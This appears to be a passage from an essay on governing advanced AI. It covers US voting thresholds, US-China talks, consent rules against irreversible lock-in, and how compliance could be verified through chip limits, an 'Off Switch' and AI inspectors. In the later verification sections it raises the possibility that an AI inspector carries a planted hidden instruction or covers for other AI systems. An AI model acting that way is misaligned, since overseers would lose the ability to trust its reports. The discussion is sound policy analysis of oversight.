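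High voting thresholds for passing laws don't safeguard against irreversible actions that the law already allows. In the United States, they protect AI developers, because a company can start training a more capable model without a special vote, but Congress needs large majorities to prevent it. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* explains that a bill needs 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to overcome delaying tactics, and 67 there plus 290 in the House to override a presidential veto. After the November 2026 elections, Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. Even if all of them supported a bill that the president opposed, they would need another 11 senators and up to 40 representatives.

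### The United States and China

The American and Chinese governments have so far agreed mainly to talk. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that they would hold a dialogue by November. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, later said they expected to exchange methods for testing models before release. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that they would also set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. But incident warnings usually come after somebody has acted, and consent requires notice beforehand.

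Presidents Trump and Xi went slightly further in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese state agency Xinhua was vaguer, saying Xi had called for AI to remain under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both versions, and neither includes a way to check compliance. If the governments kept to Bessent's version, their armies would still contain people who could refuse an order, which is some protection against a permanent seizure of power. The agreement would not cover the police or private companies.

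Competition continued during the talks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) notes that the American government had restricted remote access to some advanced chips three days before the meeting, and that Chinese ministries objected. Restricting chips limits how many actors can build dangerous AI, which weakens the unilateralist's curse. But it also gives China less reason to sign an agreement that would preserve the American lead. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global AI regulation at the same gathering.

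A slowdown might not require an agreement. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow its own developers and probably keep its lead, because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from. This challenges the common view that no country can safely slow down alone. If so, the leading country has some freedom to be careful, but its lead is only about half a year, and Chinese developers might learn to manage without American models.

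### A rule against lock-in that must itself last

A consent rule meant to prevent lock-in will not stop anyone determined to act if people can easily repeal it. But a rule that is hard to repeal is itself a form of lock-in.

An easy repeal defeats the rule. Suppose eight of ten actors must agree to an irreversible action, but six can amend the rule. Six actors who want the action can lower the threshold to six and then go ahead. The threshold for amending the rule therefore has to be at least as high as the threshold for irreversible actions. But then any three actors can also block a reform that the other seven want, including a reform of who may vote.

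An expiry date forces the group to reconsider the rule regularly. If the rule ended every twenty years unless eight of ten actors renewed it, any three could end it by refusing, and they might time an irreversible project for that moment. It would be better to let any three actors renew it, the same number that can block an irreversible action. The rule would then lapse only if at least eight actors let it. This is as demanding as repeal by eight votes, except that the rule would not continue by default.

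The choice of voters can be harder to correct than the threshold. The five vetoes on the United Nations Security Council date from 1945, and any amendment to the UN Charter needs all five permanent members to ratify it. None has given up its veto, and India, now the most populous country, still has no permanent seat. A list of ten AI companies and governments drawn up in 2026 could look just as arbitrary within a few years.

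Reviewing the membership every ten years would help, but the group would need a rule for choosing new members. If votes depended on computing power, the rule would reward people for racing to acquire more. If every mind had a vote, someone could gain a majority by copying a digital mind that agreed with them. Countries and human beings are harder to multiply, but giving votes only to them would exclude digital minds, and excluding them permanently might be a serious injustice. The safest course may be to keep the present electorate for a fixed period and to require wide agreement both to extend that period and to admit voters who can be copied.

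The remaining permanence is easier to accept if the rule covers only a few named moves. The rule's supporters also have to apply it to their own methods. Having AI systems enforce the rule forever, with nobody able to switch them off, is one of the moves in the table, so it would need upper-tier consent like the others.

These precautions may not satisfy people who fear a permanent halt more than a mistake. An OpenAI employee who signed the July letter as viemccoy promised to fight against pausing forever and against a "bureaucratic hell" of requirements that nobody could meet. A rule can partly ease this fear by stating in advance what evidence would justify going ahead, but three voters may still refuse after that evidence exists.

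### Checking that everyone complies

Verification can make restraint worthwhile for actors who don't trust one another. In the example of the two companies, suppose an inspector catches a company racing in secret with probability *q*, early enough for the other to start racing too. Both then earn 5. Cheating earns 10 − 5*q* on average, which is less than the 8 from slowing down together if *q* is above 40 percent. But transformative AI could be worth much more to whoever builds it first. If undetected cheating earned 50 instead of 10, the inspector would have to catch more than 93 percent of cheats.

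This calculation is about deterrence, but an actor who is reckless or underestimates the chance of being caught may cheat anyway. When the action is irreversible, one success is enough to defeat the rule, so inspectors must be able to stop a project as well as report it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about extinction from AI, calls this capacity an "Off Switch". The term covers the technical, legal and institutional means of halting the most advanced AI development on demand. The paper argues that people who disagree about whether to halt should still agree that humanity ought to be able to.

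Large training runs are fairly easy to find because they need many specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday describe a plan that uses this dependence on chips. For perhaps ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train advanced models and instead make chips that can run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones.

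This plan would require less surveillance than having inspectors read everyone's code, and the pause could have an end date from the start. But governments would have to account for the chips already in data centres. Holliday also mentions that the new chips could be set to run only approved models. Whoever approved the models would then control what everyone could do with AI, a large concentration of power even if it lasted only ten years.

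AI could do much of the checking. An AI inspector could read a company's records and training code, report only whether it had found a breach, and then be deleted so that it couldn't pass on trade secrets. It could review far more material than human inspectors, and rivals might accept it more readily than they would one another's employees. They would first have to agree on who had built it and whether anyone had planted a hidden instruction in it. They would also need evidence that it wouldn't cover for other AI systems. If every country used the same inspector, a single flaw would affect every inspection.

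Even an honest and accurate inspector would raise many false alarms. Suppose it reviews 10,000 large computing jobs a year, of which one breaks the rule. If it catches 99 percent of breaches and wrongly flags 1 percent of lawful jobs, it will raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. Human investigators could handle a hundred cases a year, but if the inspector shut down flagged jobs automatically, it would stop about a hundred lawful jobs every year.

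Enforcement would also require more surveillance as training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today and researchers find ways to halve that number every year. After ten years, about 100 chips would be enough. Inspectors who could once watch a few dozen data centres would then have to watch universities and small companies, and later perhaps private homes. This favours using any pause to develop defences against dangerous models, because preventing everyone from building them would become steadily more intrusive. Looking for digital minds would be more intrusive still, because inspectors would have to examine what even small computers were running.

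A system that can find and stop any forbidden project could also help someone seize power. Whoever controls it could switch off rivals' computers and leave their own running. Dividing control would make this harder. For example, any two of five governments could stop a suspicious project for thirty days, but a longer stop would require four. Two hostile governments could still interrupt a rival's work at a critical moment, so the rule might also limit how often each government could order a stop.

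It would be safer to let AI systems look for breaches and have people decide whether to stop a project and carry out that decision. This would be slower, which could be dangerous in an emergency. But someone who wanted to misuse the enforcement system would need the help of inspectors, judges and engineers in several countries, any of whom could refuse.
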